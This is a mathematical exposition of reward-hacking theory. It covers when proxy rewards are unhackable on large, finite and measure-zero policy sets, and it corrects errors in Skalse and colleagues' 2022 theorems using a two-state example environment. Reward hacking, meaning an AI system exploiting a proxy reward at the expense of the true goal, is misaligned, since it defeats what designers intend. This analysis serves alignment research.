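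Excluding very random policies does not help either. Fix a threshold δ < 1 and admit only policies that give some action a probability of at least δ in every state. Take a deterministic policy and let it choose uniformly at random with some probability below 1 − δ. Small changes to the result remain within the set. (The published proof of this corollary instead asks for a random share above δ, which appears to be a slip.)

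The policies within any fixed distance of a base policy also form a large set. Developers often keep a system close to its starting policy during training. A tight limit on that distance can reduce the true value lost in a reversal, but it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable unless the remaining policies contain no open set. Some infinite sets are not large, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

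The result is the same for every large set. Once H1 and H2 coincide, the two rewards have the same ties throughout the flat space, which contains the visit counts of every policy. Two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on one large set are therefore equivalent on the set of all policies. If a proxy is hackable on the set of all stationary policies, a designer cannot make it unhackable by restricting the policies to a smaller set that is still large.

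### Which proxies remain

When H1 and H2 coincide, the value under R2 changes in proportion to the value under R1 in every direction within the flat space. The factor c is positive, since a negative factor would reverse every strict ranking. Subtracting c·R1 from R2 then leaves a reward that gives all policies the same value. On a large set, every unhackable and non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward therefore has the form

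proxy = c × true reward + trivial reward, with c > 0.

The trivial part comes from potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum, the potentials of all later states cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. As *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains, the policy does not affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The first section's trivial reward (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5) is potential shaping with Φ = 1 in state 0 and −1 in state 1.

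Rewards that depend on the next state allow one more kind of trivial change. A designer can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another so that the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate describe this operation, called S′-redistribution, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates their theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The reward R(s, a) used here is already averaged over next states, so S′-redistribution does not apply to it.

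Whether a reward is trivial can depend on the environment. Suppose a fault swaps the effects of the two actions, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 to state 0. Under the reward (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5), always taking action 0 then has a value of 2, and always taking action 1 has a value of −2. A proxy that includes this reward may no longer be equivalent to the true reward. Potential shaping avoids this problem if the designer computes it from the actual next state instead of fixing its average for each state and action.

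*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a way to check the trivial part without comparing policies. A reward is trivial exactly when, in every reachable state, all actions are worth the same under it, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. This leads to a test for any large policy set:

1. Choose two policies with different true values, and divide their difference in proxy value by their difference in true value. Call the result c.
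2. If c is negative, the two policies are already a hacking pair.
3. Otherwise, subtract c times the true reward from the proxy and check whether the remainder is trivial. If it is not, the proxy is hackable.

If the remainder is trivial, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward when c is positive and trivial when c is zero. For the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), comparing π10 with π00 gives c = 1, and the remainder is (0, 0, 0, −1). This remainder penalises only staying in state 1, so it is not trivial, and the proxy fails. The amount of calculation does not grow with the number of policies, as it does in the pairwise test for finite lists. But this test requires the full true reward function, while the pairwise test needs only the true ranking.

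According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, two rewards on the set of all stochastic policies "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". This is false for equivalent proxies, such as the double of a non-constant reward, which the theorem in the body of the paper allows for. "Constant" is also too narrow, because a trivial reward, such as a potential-shaping term, can take different values in different states.

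The omission makes little practical difference for a reward estimated from data. The equivalent proxies have |S| + 1 free parameters, one for the scale and one for the potential of each state, while a reward has |S||A| entries. With ten states and four actions, the equivalent proxies form an 11-dimensional set in a 40-dimensional space, and an estimate with independent errors in its entries has probability zero of being in that set. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and so cannot be safely optimised. The theorem supports the claim about hackability. It supports the claim about safety only if "safely" means with no possible reversal, and it does not show that training will find a serious one. Their milder practical advice is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate the policy before deploying it.

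The same problem arises when a system is given a simple reward for one narrow task that leaves out everything else people care about. If the true reward covers those other concerns, the simple reward is a proxy for it. On a large policy set, that proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward does.

### An impossibility result from other premises

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also argues that reward hacking is inevitable, but on different grounds. N agents, both people and AI systems, must exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, their expectations for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M·N²·log(1/ε), even if the agents are fully rational and have unlimited computing power.

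Nayebi's claim about reward hacking concerns agents with limited computing power and finitely many samples. Hacking is inevitable in this setting because, when the space of possible situations is large, the samples systematically miss rare, high-loss situations. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of trying to cover everything evenly. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies even when the designer knows the true reward, the proxy and the environment exactly. Better sampling can therefore help with the problem Nayebi describes, but it cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable on a large policy set.

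## When a finite policy set admits a safe imperfect proxy

A large policy set admits no safe imperfect proxy, but Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that a finite set nearly always admits one. Their theorem covers every environment and every true reward. If a finite policy set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the condition on visit counts is slightly too weak, but the idea of the proof still works once the condition is corrected.

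### From the true reward to its negative

Suppose first that the true reward R is trivial on the policy set. It then ranks no policy strictly above another, so no proxy can reverse its ranking, and any non-trivial proxy is unhackable. Such a proxy exists because two of the policies, π and π′, have different visit counts F(π) and F(π′). If the proxy reward is the difference F(π′) − F(π), the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squares of the difference's entries, which is positive.

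If R is not trivial, the proof changes it gradually into −R. For any two policies that R ranks strictly, let d be the visit counts of the better policy minus those of the worse. The difference in their values is the dot product of the changing reward with d. This difference starts positive, ends negative and changes continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Each strict preference therefore becomes a tie before it reverses.

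A finite policy set has finitely many pairs, so there is a first point at which one or more of these ties occur. Let R′ be the reward at that point. At least one strict preference of R is a tie under R′, so R′ is not equivalent to R. No strict preference has reversed yet, so R′ is unhackable. If R′ is also non-trivial, it is a safe imperfect proxy.

Policies that tie under R may have different values under R′. This doesn't create a hacking pair, which requires a strict preference under both rewards. But it means that R′ need not be a simplification, which is a proxy that only turns strict preferences into ties.

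The argument fails for infinite sets because there may be no first tie. For example, on the set of all stationary policies in the two-state environment, any change to the last entry of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), however small, reverses the ranking of some pair of policies.

The path also has to avoid trivial rewards, which rules out the straight path from R to −R because it passes through the zero reward, where all the policies tie.

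### The first tie in the two-state environment

A path only has to reach a reward that reverses some strict preference, and doesn't have to go all the way to −R. In the two-state environment, lowering the last entry of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) by t gives (0, 3, 2, 2 − t).

| t | π00 | π01 | π11 | π10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
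| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 5 |

At t = 0.5, the proxy still ranks the four policies in the same order as the true reward. At t = 1, the first tie appears, between π00 and π01, and the reward is the safe imperfect proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). At t = 1.5, these two policies have swapped order, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues picture the path as a rotation. Each policy's visit counts are a point, and the reward defines parallel contour lines through points of equal value. Changing the reward turns the lines, and the first tie occurs when one line passes through two policies whose values differ under the true reward. In their drawing, a turn meant to swap one pair of policies ties a different pair first. The same thing happens here if we lower the last entry to tie π01 with π11. Those two policies tie only at t = 5, long after π00 and π01 have changed places.

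### Why two policies are not enough

Now suppose the policy set contains only π00 and π01. Their visit counts differ, so the set meets the condition of the 2022 theorem. The true reward ranks π01 higher. A proxy that also ranks π01 higher is equivalent to the true reward on this set, one that ties the two policies is trivial, and one that ranks π00 higher is hackable. This set therefore has no safe imperfect proxy, and the theorem as published is false.

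The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) is safe and imperfect on the four deterministic policies, but it is trivial on these two because it ties π00 with π01. The same tie does not make it trivial on the larger set because it still ranks other policies there.

The same argument applies to any two policies that the true reward ranks strictly. The guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also compares only two policies. If the repaired proxy ranks its own optimal policy strictly above the reference policy, the true reward does not rank that optimal policy below the reference policy.

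### The mistake in the dimension count

The mistake is in the step that finds a path around the trivial rewards. Rewards are points in a space of |S||A| dimensions. Only a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer, can divide this space and separate R from −R. The 2022 proof is meant to show that the trivial rewards fill at most |S||A| − 2 dimensions.

The proof starts by counting the linearly independent visit-count vectors in the policy set. Any two different visit-count vectors are linearly independent because their entries add up to the same total, 1/(1 − γ), so neither can be a multiple of the other. The proof then assumes that each independent vector removes one dimension from the space of trivial rewards, which would leave at most |S||A| − 2 dimensions.

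That count would be right if a trivial reward had to give every policy a value of zero, because each independent vector would then impose its own equation, R · F(π) = 0. But a trivial reward only has to give every policy the same value, which can be any number. The equations it has to satisfy are therefore

R · (F(π′) − F(π)) = 0,

one for each pair of policies. With two policies there is only one such equation, and its solutions form a hyperplane.

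For π00 and π01 in the two-state environment, rewards have four entries, so the 2022 count allows at most two independent trivial rewards. There are in fact three:

| Reward | Value of π00 | Value of π01 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

With only two policies, a reward is trivial when the policies tie. The trivial rewards form a three-dimensional hyperplane in the four-dimensional space. The true reward is on one side of it and its negative is on the other, so every path between them crosses the hyperplane at a trivial reward.

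In general, the set of trivial rewards has dimension |S||A| − k, where k is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the policies' visit counts (their affine dimension). For two policies with different visit counts, k = 1, because two distinct points lie on a line.

### The corrected theorem

The corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces the condition "at least two policies with different visit counts" with the condition that the visit counts are not collinear, that is, not all on one straight line. In any environment, if a finite policy set meets this condition, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

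If the visit counts are not collinear, those of some three policies form a triangle. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in visit counts between one corner and the other two. Neither is a multiple of the other. A trivial reward must have zero dot product with both, so the trivial rewards fill at most |S||A| − 2 dimensions. They therefore cannot separate a nontrivial reward R from −R, just as a line in three-dimensional space cannot separate two points, although a plane can.

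One can also write down a path explicitly. Choose a reward Q that is not the sum of a multiple of R and a trivial reward. This is possible because those sums fill at most |S||A| − 1 dimensions. Then follow

cos θ · R + sin θ · Q

as θ goes from 0° to 180°. The path starts at R and ends at −R, neither of which is trivial. Suppose a reward strictly between the two ends were trivial. One could then solve for Q and write it as a multiple of R plus a trivial reward, which the choice of Q rules out. So the path avoids all the trivial rewards, and the rest of the 2022 proof goes through unchanged.

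In the two-state environment, Q = (0, 0, 0, −1) satisfies the requirement. The first tie occurs at 45°, where the reward is (0, 3, 2, 1) divided by √2. Dividing by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies, so this is the same proxy as before. With Q = (0, 0, 0, 1), the path goes around the other side of the trivial rewards, and the first tie is between π10 and π11. There the path reaches the other safe imperfect proxy on the edge of the cone, (0, 3, 2, 7/3), again up to a positive factor.

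### Why the condition is necessary

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that no weaker condition on the visit counts would do. Suppose they all lie on one line, and choose two policies π₀ and π₁ at different points on it. The visit counts of any policy π in the set are then

F(π) = F(π₀) + c(π) · (F(π₁) − F(π₀))

for some number c(π), which gives the policy's position on the line. By linearity, its value under any reward is

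J(π) = J(π₀) + c(π) · (J(π₁) − J(π₀)).

The reward affects the ranking only through the sign of J(π₁) − J(π₀). Policies further along the line are better if this difference is positive and worse if it is negative, and all the policies tie if it is zero. If the true reward is non-trivial, a proxy is therefore equivalent to it when the proxy's difference has the same sign, hackable when the sign is opposite, and trivial when the difference is zero. The proof does not use the number of policies, so it also holds for infinite collinear sets.

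A trivial true reward is an exception, because every proxy is unhackable with respect to it, even on a collinear set. For non-trivial true rewards, the two results together imply that a finite policy set admits a safe imperfect proxy if and only if its visit counts are not collinear.

### Which policy sets are collinear

Two policies always have collinear visit counts, but three or more usually do not. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission of the collinear case "a minor oversight" because that case is degenerate and easy to exclude.

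The smallest policy sets that admit a safe imperfect proxy have three policies. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues consider a single choice among three options, a, b and c, with one policy for each. The visit counts form a triangle, and a suitable reward can produce any ranking of the three. If the true reward ranks them a < b < c, two rankings are safe but imperfect, a = b < c and a < b = c. If the true ranking is a = b < c, there are four, a < b < c, b < a < c, a < b = c and b < a = c.

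Longer lists can still be collinear if their policies differ in only one respect. Suppose the policies act identically in every state but one, and in that state they differ only in how they divide a fixed probability between two actions. Their visit counts then have a single degree of freedom, so they lie on a line. In the two-state environment, consider the policies that always take action 0 in state 0 and take action 1 in state 1 with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. This list has 11 policies and 55 pairs, but its visit counts all lie on the line segment between those of π00 and π01. A designer could easily produce a list like this by varying a single probability.

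When the policies' visit counts are collinear, comparing any two policies with different visit counts is enough to tell whether a given proxy is safe for the whole list. If the true reward and the proxy both rank the first strictly above the second, they rank all the policies identically.

A list is collinear if subtracting one policy's visit counts from each of the others' leaves only multiples of a single vector. Equivalently, the 2022 theorem becomes correct if it requires three linearly independent visit counts instead of two different ones.

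### What happens as the list grows

The corrected theorem guarantees that some safe imperfect proxy exists for each list and true reward. It does not imply that a particular proxy is safe, or that a proxy that is safe on one list remains safe on a longer one. Each added policy brings new comparisons, which can remove proxies from the cone of unhackable proxies but never add them.

The policies p and q from the previous section show how this works. In terms of a = J(π01) − J(π00) and b = J(π10) − J(π00), the unhackable proxies on the four deterministic policies satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 3a. The value of p exceeds that of π00 by 0.1b, and the value of q exceeds it by 0.8a. The true reward has a = 1 and b = 4, so it ranks q above p. An unhackable proxy must therefore satisfy 0.8a ≥ 0.1b, or b ≤ 8a. The other eight new comparisons add nothing further, and the cone becomes

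3a ≤ b ≤ 8a.

The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) has a = 0 and b = 4, so it is now outside the cone. The theorem still holds for the six policies, but with a different proxy, such as (0, 3, 2, 1.5), which gives p and q the same value of 1.4 and leaves all the other preferences unchanged. A designer who had relied on the old proxy would need to raise its last entry by at least 0.5.

Longer lists of policies narrow the cone further. In the space of visit counts, p lies on the line from π00 to π10, and q on the line from π00 to π01. The table shows the cone after adding policies at regular steps along both lines, and the values of x for which the proxy (0, 3, 2, x) is unhackable. The true reward has x = 2.

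| Policy set | Number of policies | Cone | Unhackable values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four deterministic policies | 4 | a ≥ 0, b ≥ 3a | 1 to 2.33 |
| with p and q | 6 | 3a ≤ b ≤ 8a | 1.5 to 2.33 |
| with steps of one tenth | 22 | 3.75a ≤ b ≤ 4.5a | 1.89 to 2.07 |
| with steps of one hundredth | 202 | 3.96a ≤ b ≤ 4.04a | 1.99 to 2.01 |

As the steps become smaller, the cone narrows toward the ray b = 4a, and only that ray remains for the set of all stationary policies. Every finite list in this sequence still has safe imperfect proxies. In the last two rows, every unhackable proxy of this form except x = 2 is a safe imperfect proxy, because it breaks some of the true reward's ties. But with 202 policies, none of these proxies differs from the true reward by much more than 0.01 in the last entry.

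### Whether the finite result helps in practice

Skalse, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, doubts that the finite result will be of much practical help. He argues in a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, that one can slightly perturb any reward to get another that is almost the same on a given finite set of policies.

This describes the list of 202 policies well, but not the list of four. In the list of four, a slight change to the last entry leaves the proxy equivalent to the true reward, and the proxy becomes safe but imperfect only if that entry falls by 1 or rises by 1/3. On a short list with large differences in value, a proxy can be quite inaccurate and still be unhackable.

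A simple bound shows how this room for error depends on the list. If each entry of the proxy is within η of the true reward, the difference in value between two policies changes by at most 2η/(1 − γ), because each policy's visit counts sum to 1/(1 − γ). Let g be the smallest non-zero difference in true value on the list. The proxy is then certain to be unhackable if

η ≤ g(1 − γ)/2.

For the four deterministic policies, g is 0.5 and γ is 0.5, so an error of up to 0.125 in every entry is harmless. The bound is cautious because it allows for the worst combination of errors. An error in the last entry alone can be larger, as the table shows.

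With more policies, the smallest difference between their values is usually smaller. Suppose all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If n policies all have different values, the smallest difference is at most 1/((n − 1)(1 − γ)), and the bound allows an error of at most 1/(2(n − 1)). An environment with ten states and four actions has 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If no two of them have the same value, the bound allows an error of less than one two-millionth in each entry. A proxy with larger errors may still be unhackable, but the designer would have to compare the policies to show this.

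A finite policy set alone therefore offers little protection against reward hacking. A computer stores action probabilities to a limited number of digits, so any real system can use only finitely many stationary policies, and the corrected theorem nearly always applies. But these policies are so close together that the system is in practice in the same position as one with a large policy set.

The finite case is more useful when a designer has a few finished policies and wants to choose one to deploy. Even then, the existence theorem does not help with the choice, because its proof starts from the true reward, and a designer who knows the true reward can use it to rank the candidates directly. A rough proxy may still be good enough if the candidates' true values are far apart. To rely on this, the designer needs an independent estimate of those differences. The system must also stop learning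 once deployed, since further learning could produce a policy that is not on the list.

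## When a proxy can ignore distinctions without reversing any

A safe imperfect proxy can differ from the true reward in two ways. It can tie policies that the true reward ranks strictly, and it can separate policies that the true reward ties. A simplification differs only in the first way. Skalse and colleagues define a reward with value J2 as a simplification of one with value J1 if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

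J1(π) < J1(π′) implies J2(π) ≤ J2(π′), and

J1(π) = J1(π′) implies J2(π) = J2(π′),

and if J2 ties at least one pair that J1 does not. A reward of zero everywhere is a simplification of every non-trivial reward, so only non-trivial simplifications are of interest.

In the two-state environment, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) is a simplification of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) on the four deterministic policies, because it ties π00 with π01 and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. The first section's arrival proxy is safe but not a simplification, because it ranks π10 above π00, two policies that its true reward ties. If the true reward has no ties for a proxy to break, every safe imperfect proxy is a simplification.

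### Why a designer would want a simplification

A simplification describes a narrower task that never conflicts with the full goal. Skalse's Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, illustrates this with the functions tanh and ReLU. Tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is zero for negative inputs and rises only for positive ones. ReLU therefore ignores differences between negative inputs, but any change of input that increases ReLU also increases tanh. A reward related to human preferences as ReLU is to tanh would be safe to optimise without capturing all their details. Such a reward can exist on some finite policy sets, but no non-trivial one exists on a large policy set, because value is linear in visit counts and a linear function cannot be flat in one region and rise in another.

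If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 2 and 4, the cleaning robot's eight policies have true values from 0 to 7. A designer who leaves out the attic gets the proxy [0, 2, 4], which lowers each odd value by 1, tying 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. This proxy is a simplification of the true reward. A robot that maximises the proxy cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and earns a true value of at least 6 whether or not it cleans the attic.

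Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube. Any reward that values cleaning everything the same as cleaning everything but the attic must give zero for the attic. It therefore ties every pair of policies that differ only in whether they clean the attic, which flattens the cube into a square. Leaving out a room can still reverse a preference, as the second section showed.

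Moving between tied policies does not change the true value, but a proxy that breaks ties can cause trouble when a designer revises it in stages, because unhackability is not transitive. For example, [1, 1, 0] is safe for the true reward [1, 1, 1], and [1, 0, 0] is safe for [1, 1, 0], but [1, 0, 0] is hackable with respect to [1, 1, 1]. Each step breaks a tie, and together the two steps produce a reversal. This cannot happen with simplifications, because a simplification of a simplification is also a simplification of the original reward. Starting from [1, 2, 4], the designer can drop the attic and then the bedroom, and the resulting proxy, [0, 0, 4], is still safe.

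Skalse and colleagues also show that two simplifications of the same reward are unhackable with respect to each other. A designer could therefore give two systems different simplifications as narrow tasks, and neither task would reverse the other's ranking of any two policies. However, two rewards that share a simplification may be hackable with respect to each other. For example, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) simplifies both (0, 3, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 2, 0.5), but these two rewards rank π00 and π01 in opposite ways. Such a proxy can be useful to a designer who is sure of every other comparison but cannot tell which of those two policies is better.

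The truly best policy is always among the best under a simplification, so an agent that fully maximises the proxy can lose true value only if the new ties are at the top. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) ties the two worst policies, so such an agent loses nothing. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 7/3) ties the two best, π11 and π10, so the agent may end up with a true value of 4.5 instead of 5. Skalse and colleagues compare such ties with quantilization, which picks a policy at random from the best few per cent instead of taking the single best. A simplification can also tie policies in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking.

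A simplification must contain an exact tie that the true reward lacks. A reward estimated from noisy data will almost never have one by chance, so the designer has to build it in, for example by setting a room's reward to zero.

### A test for whether one exists

Every finite policy set with non-collinear visit counts has a safe imperfect proxy for every true reward, but some true rewards have no non-trivial simplification. Skalse and colleagues give a test, their Theorem 3, which works as follows once a mistake in its last step is corrected:

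1. Group the policies by true value, so that each group contains policies that tie.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others.
3. Pool the differences from all the groups and count how many are linearly independent. Call this number t, the number of independent tie directions.
4. Find k, the affine dimension of the visit counts of the whole policy set. The true reward has a non-trivial simplification if and only if t ≤ k − 2.

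A simplification has to keep every tie of the true reward R, so its dot product with each difference in step 3 must be zero. These are t independent equations, and the rewards that satisfy them form a space of |S||A| − t dimensions. This space contains both R and −R. It also contains the trivial rewards, which form a space of |S||A| − k dimensions, as the previous section explained, so it has k − t more dimensions than the space of trivial rewards.

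If k − t is 0, every reward that keeps the ties is trivial, including R, and there is nothing to simplify. If k − t is 1, the trivial rewards divide the space in two, with R on one side and −R on the other. Rewards on R's side are equivalent to R, because each is a positive multiple of R plus a trivial reward, while those on the other side reverse R's whole ranking. The only possible simplification is therefore a trivial one.

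If k − t is 2 or more, there is a path from R to −R that keeps all the ties and avoids the trivial rewards. The reward where the first new tie appears on this path is a non-trivial simplification of R. The argument is the same as for safe imperfect proxies, except that the path must also keep the ties.

Ties in the true reward therefore leave fewer ways to simplify it. In the cleaning example, the lists of rooms take the place of visit counts, and k is 3. If the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the three single-room lists tie, which gives two independent tie directions, one more than the test allows. A proxy that keeps these ties has to give every room the same reward, so it is equivalent to the true reward, trivial or a complete reversal. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe for this true reward only because it breaks ties.

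The number t counts the independent directions among the ties, so several ties in the same direction add only one to it. Under the true reward [1, 1, 3], the attic ties with the bedroom, and the attic and kitchen tie with the bedroom and kitchen. Both ties exchange the attic for the bedroom, so t is 1, and [1, 1, 2] is a non-trivial simplification. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that an agent can pass on either side without losing reward before doing different things. The choice of side creates a tie in each group of policies, but these ties add only one to t if the choice changes the visit counts by the same amount each time.

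They also suggest that a less diverse policy set has more potential for simplification. This is right when removing policies removes tie directions and leaves k unchanged. But removing policies can also lower k, which leaves less room for simplification, and the least diverse sets, those with collinear visit counts, have no non-trivial simplification. For the set of all deterministic policies, k is |S|(|A| − 1). With ten states and four actions, k is 30, so a true reward can have up to 28 independent tie directions and still have a non-trivial simplification.

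### Every ranking in the two-state environment

Skalse and colleagues used a computer to list every ranking that some reward can produce on the four deterministic policies of the two-state environment. Twelve of these rankings have no ties. The table shows six, and the other six are their reverses. The right-hand column lists the pairs of policies that a non-trivial simplification can tie.

| True ranking, worst to best | Possible ties |
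|---|---|
| π10 < π00 < π11 < π01 | π00 = π11, or π11 = π01 |
| π10 < π00 < π01 < π11 | π01 = π11, or π10 = π00 |
| π00 < π10 < π01 < π11 | π00 = π10, or π10 = π01 |
| π00 < π01 < π10 < π11 | π01 = π10, or π10 = π11 |
| π00 < π01 < π11 < π10 | π11 = π10, or π00 = π01 |
| π01 < π00 < π11 < π10 | π00 = π01, or π00 = π11 |

In each ranking, either of two neighbouring pairs out of the three can tie, but not both at once, and which two depends on the ranking. The fifth row is the ranking of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). The second section showed that a safe proxy for this reward can tie the middle pair, π01 and π11, only by tying all four policies.

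The twelve strict rankings and another twelve with exactly one tied pair make up the 24 that Skalse and colleagues count in the workshop version of their paper. A ranking with one tied pair can only be simplified further by tying everything, which is trivial. So in this environment a reward with no ties has two kinds of non-trivial simplification, and a reward with one tie has none.

The test gives the same result. The visit counts lie in a plane, so k is 2 and the test requires t = 0. The true reward (0, 0, 0, 1) ties π00 with π10. It has a region of safe imperfect proxies, as shown in the second section, but they all break this tie, so none of them is a simplification.

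Longer lists of policies often have the same limit. On the previous section's list of 22 policies, the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) still has safe imperfect proxies. But the policy one tenth of the way from π00 to π10 ties with the policy four tenths of the way from π00 to π01, both at a value of 1.4. In a plane, that one tie rules out every non-trivial simplification.

### The mistake in the published test

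The published theorem takes the dimension of the policy set to be D, the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors, and requires t ≤ D − 2. But visit counts always sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the smallest flat space that contains them never passes through the origin, and D is always k + 1. The published condition is therefore t ≤ k − 1, so its bound on t is one too high. It gives the wrong answer only when t = k − 1, where it always predicts a simplification that does not exist.

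| Policy set | True reward | t | D | k | Published test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four deterministic policies | (0, 3, 2, 2) | 0 | 3 | 2 | exists | exists |
| four deterministic policies | (0, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | exists | none |
| four deterministic policies | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | exists | none |
| π00 and π01 only | (0, 3, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | exists | none |

The second row contradicts the enumeration by Skalse and colleagues. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) already ties π00 with π01, and they found that no reward ties three of the policies without tying the fourth. The only other way to add a tie is to tie π11 with π10, and no ranking on their list has two separate ties. They also state, correctly, that some rewards have no non-trivial simplification on the deterministic policies, but by their published test, every non-trivial reward in this environment would have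 one.

An even simpler case is a single choice among three options with the true ranking a = b < c. A simplification must keep a and b tied, so the only tie it can add makes all three equal, which is trivial. The published test still predicts a non-trivial simplification, because t is 1 and D is 3.

The mistake enters the proof where it treats a reward as trivial only if its vector is zero. The reward (1, 1, 1, 1) is not zero, but it gives every policy in the two-state environment a value of 2. Starting from (0, 3, 2, 1), one can follow the path

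cos θ · (0, 3, 2, 1) + sin θ · (1, 1, 1, 1)

from 0° to 180°. It keeps the tie between π00 and π01 and never passes through zero, so by the published argument its first new tie should give a non-trivial simplification. The ranking stays the same until 90°, where the path reaches the constant reward and all four policies tie at once. After that the ranking is reversed.

The same miscount affects Corollary 3 of the 2022 paper, according to which a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a finite set has at least two policies and they all have different true values. The set containing only π00 and π01 is a counterexample, because the only possible tie is between those two policies, and that makes the proxy trivial. The previous section's list of 11 policies that differ only in how often they take action 1 in state 1 is another counterexample. The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) gives them 11 different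 values, but their visit counts are collinear, so any proxy that ties two of them ties them all.

The corollary is correct if it also requires that the visit counts are not collinear. Then k is at least 2 and t is 0, which satisfies the corrected test. The corollary with this added condition also follows from the corrected existence theorem, because a true reward without ties has no safe imperfect proxies other than simplifications.

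Neither Theorem 3 nor Corollary 3 seems to have a published correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects only the existence theorem and does not discuss simplification. The conference page for the paper by Skalse and colleagues lists no erratum. The corrected versions therefore rest only on the derivation and counterexamples above.

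## Policy sets that are infinite but have no volume

A policy set can be infinite without being large. In the two-state environment, a stationary policy is a point in a square whose axes are the probabilities of taking action 1 in state 0 and in state 1. A curve in this square contains infinitely many policies but has no area, so it contains no open set. Neither the theorem for large sets nor the one for finite sets applies to it. Skalse and colleagues say that their characterisation of infinite policy sets "remains incomplete". They give two examples, one with a safe imperfect proxy and one without.

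### A single policy and a line segment

Both examples start from three policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks them C < B < A, and the proxy ranks them C = B < A. Each policy set consists of one of the three policies and the line segment between the other two. Points on a segment are mixtures of the policies at its ends, and value is linear along the segment if mixing policies means averaging their visit counts.

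The first set contains A and the segment from B to C. The proxy gives every policy on the segment the same value, lower than A's. It therefore ties policies that the true reward ranks differently but reverses none of the true reward's rankings, so it is a non-trivial simplification.

In the second set, the proxy reverses a pair. Skalse and colleagues give the same formula for this set as for the first, in both the preprint and the conference version. This must be a misprint, because the first set contains no reversed pair. They probably meant the set made up of B and the segment from A to C, which fits the caption of their drawing.

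The two-state environment is an example of both. Let A be π10, B be π01 and C be π00, and let the true reward be (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). The true values of A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, and their proxy values are 5, 1 and 1. The segment from π00 to π10 contains the policy p from the third section, which forms a hacking pair with π01, so the proxy is hackable on the second set.

The two sets differ in whether the single policy's true value lies within the segment's range. In the first set, π10 has a true value of 5, while the segment's values run from 1 to 2. In the second, π01 has a true value of 2 and the segment's values run from 1 to 5, so some policies on the segment are slightly worse than π01 and others slightly better. An unhackable proxy cannot reverse either comparison, so it must give π01 the same value as the policy one quarter of the way along the segment, whose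 true value is also 2. With a = J(π01) − J(π00) and b = J(π10) − J(π00) as before, this means b = 4a. Every non-trivial unhackable proxy on the second set is therefore equivalent to the true reward, just as on a large set.

### A safe imperfect proxy on a connected path

The first set has a gap between A and the segment, but a safe imperfect proxy does not require a gap. An example is the path in visit-count space that goes straight from π00 to π01 and then straight to π10. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the visit counts of stationary policies form a convex set, so each point on this path belongs to a stationary policy.

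| Point on the path | Action 1 in state 0 | Action 1 in state 1 | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| halfway to π01 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| π01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| halfway to π10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| π10 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The true value rises along the whole path. The proxy value stays at 1 on the first leg and rises on the second. Since the proxy value never falls, the proxy is unhackable on the path, but it is imperfect because its value doesn't rise on the first leg.

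The path has to bend for this to work, because collinear visit counts leave no safe imperfect proxy for a non-trivial true reward.

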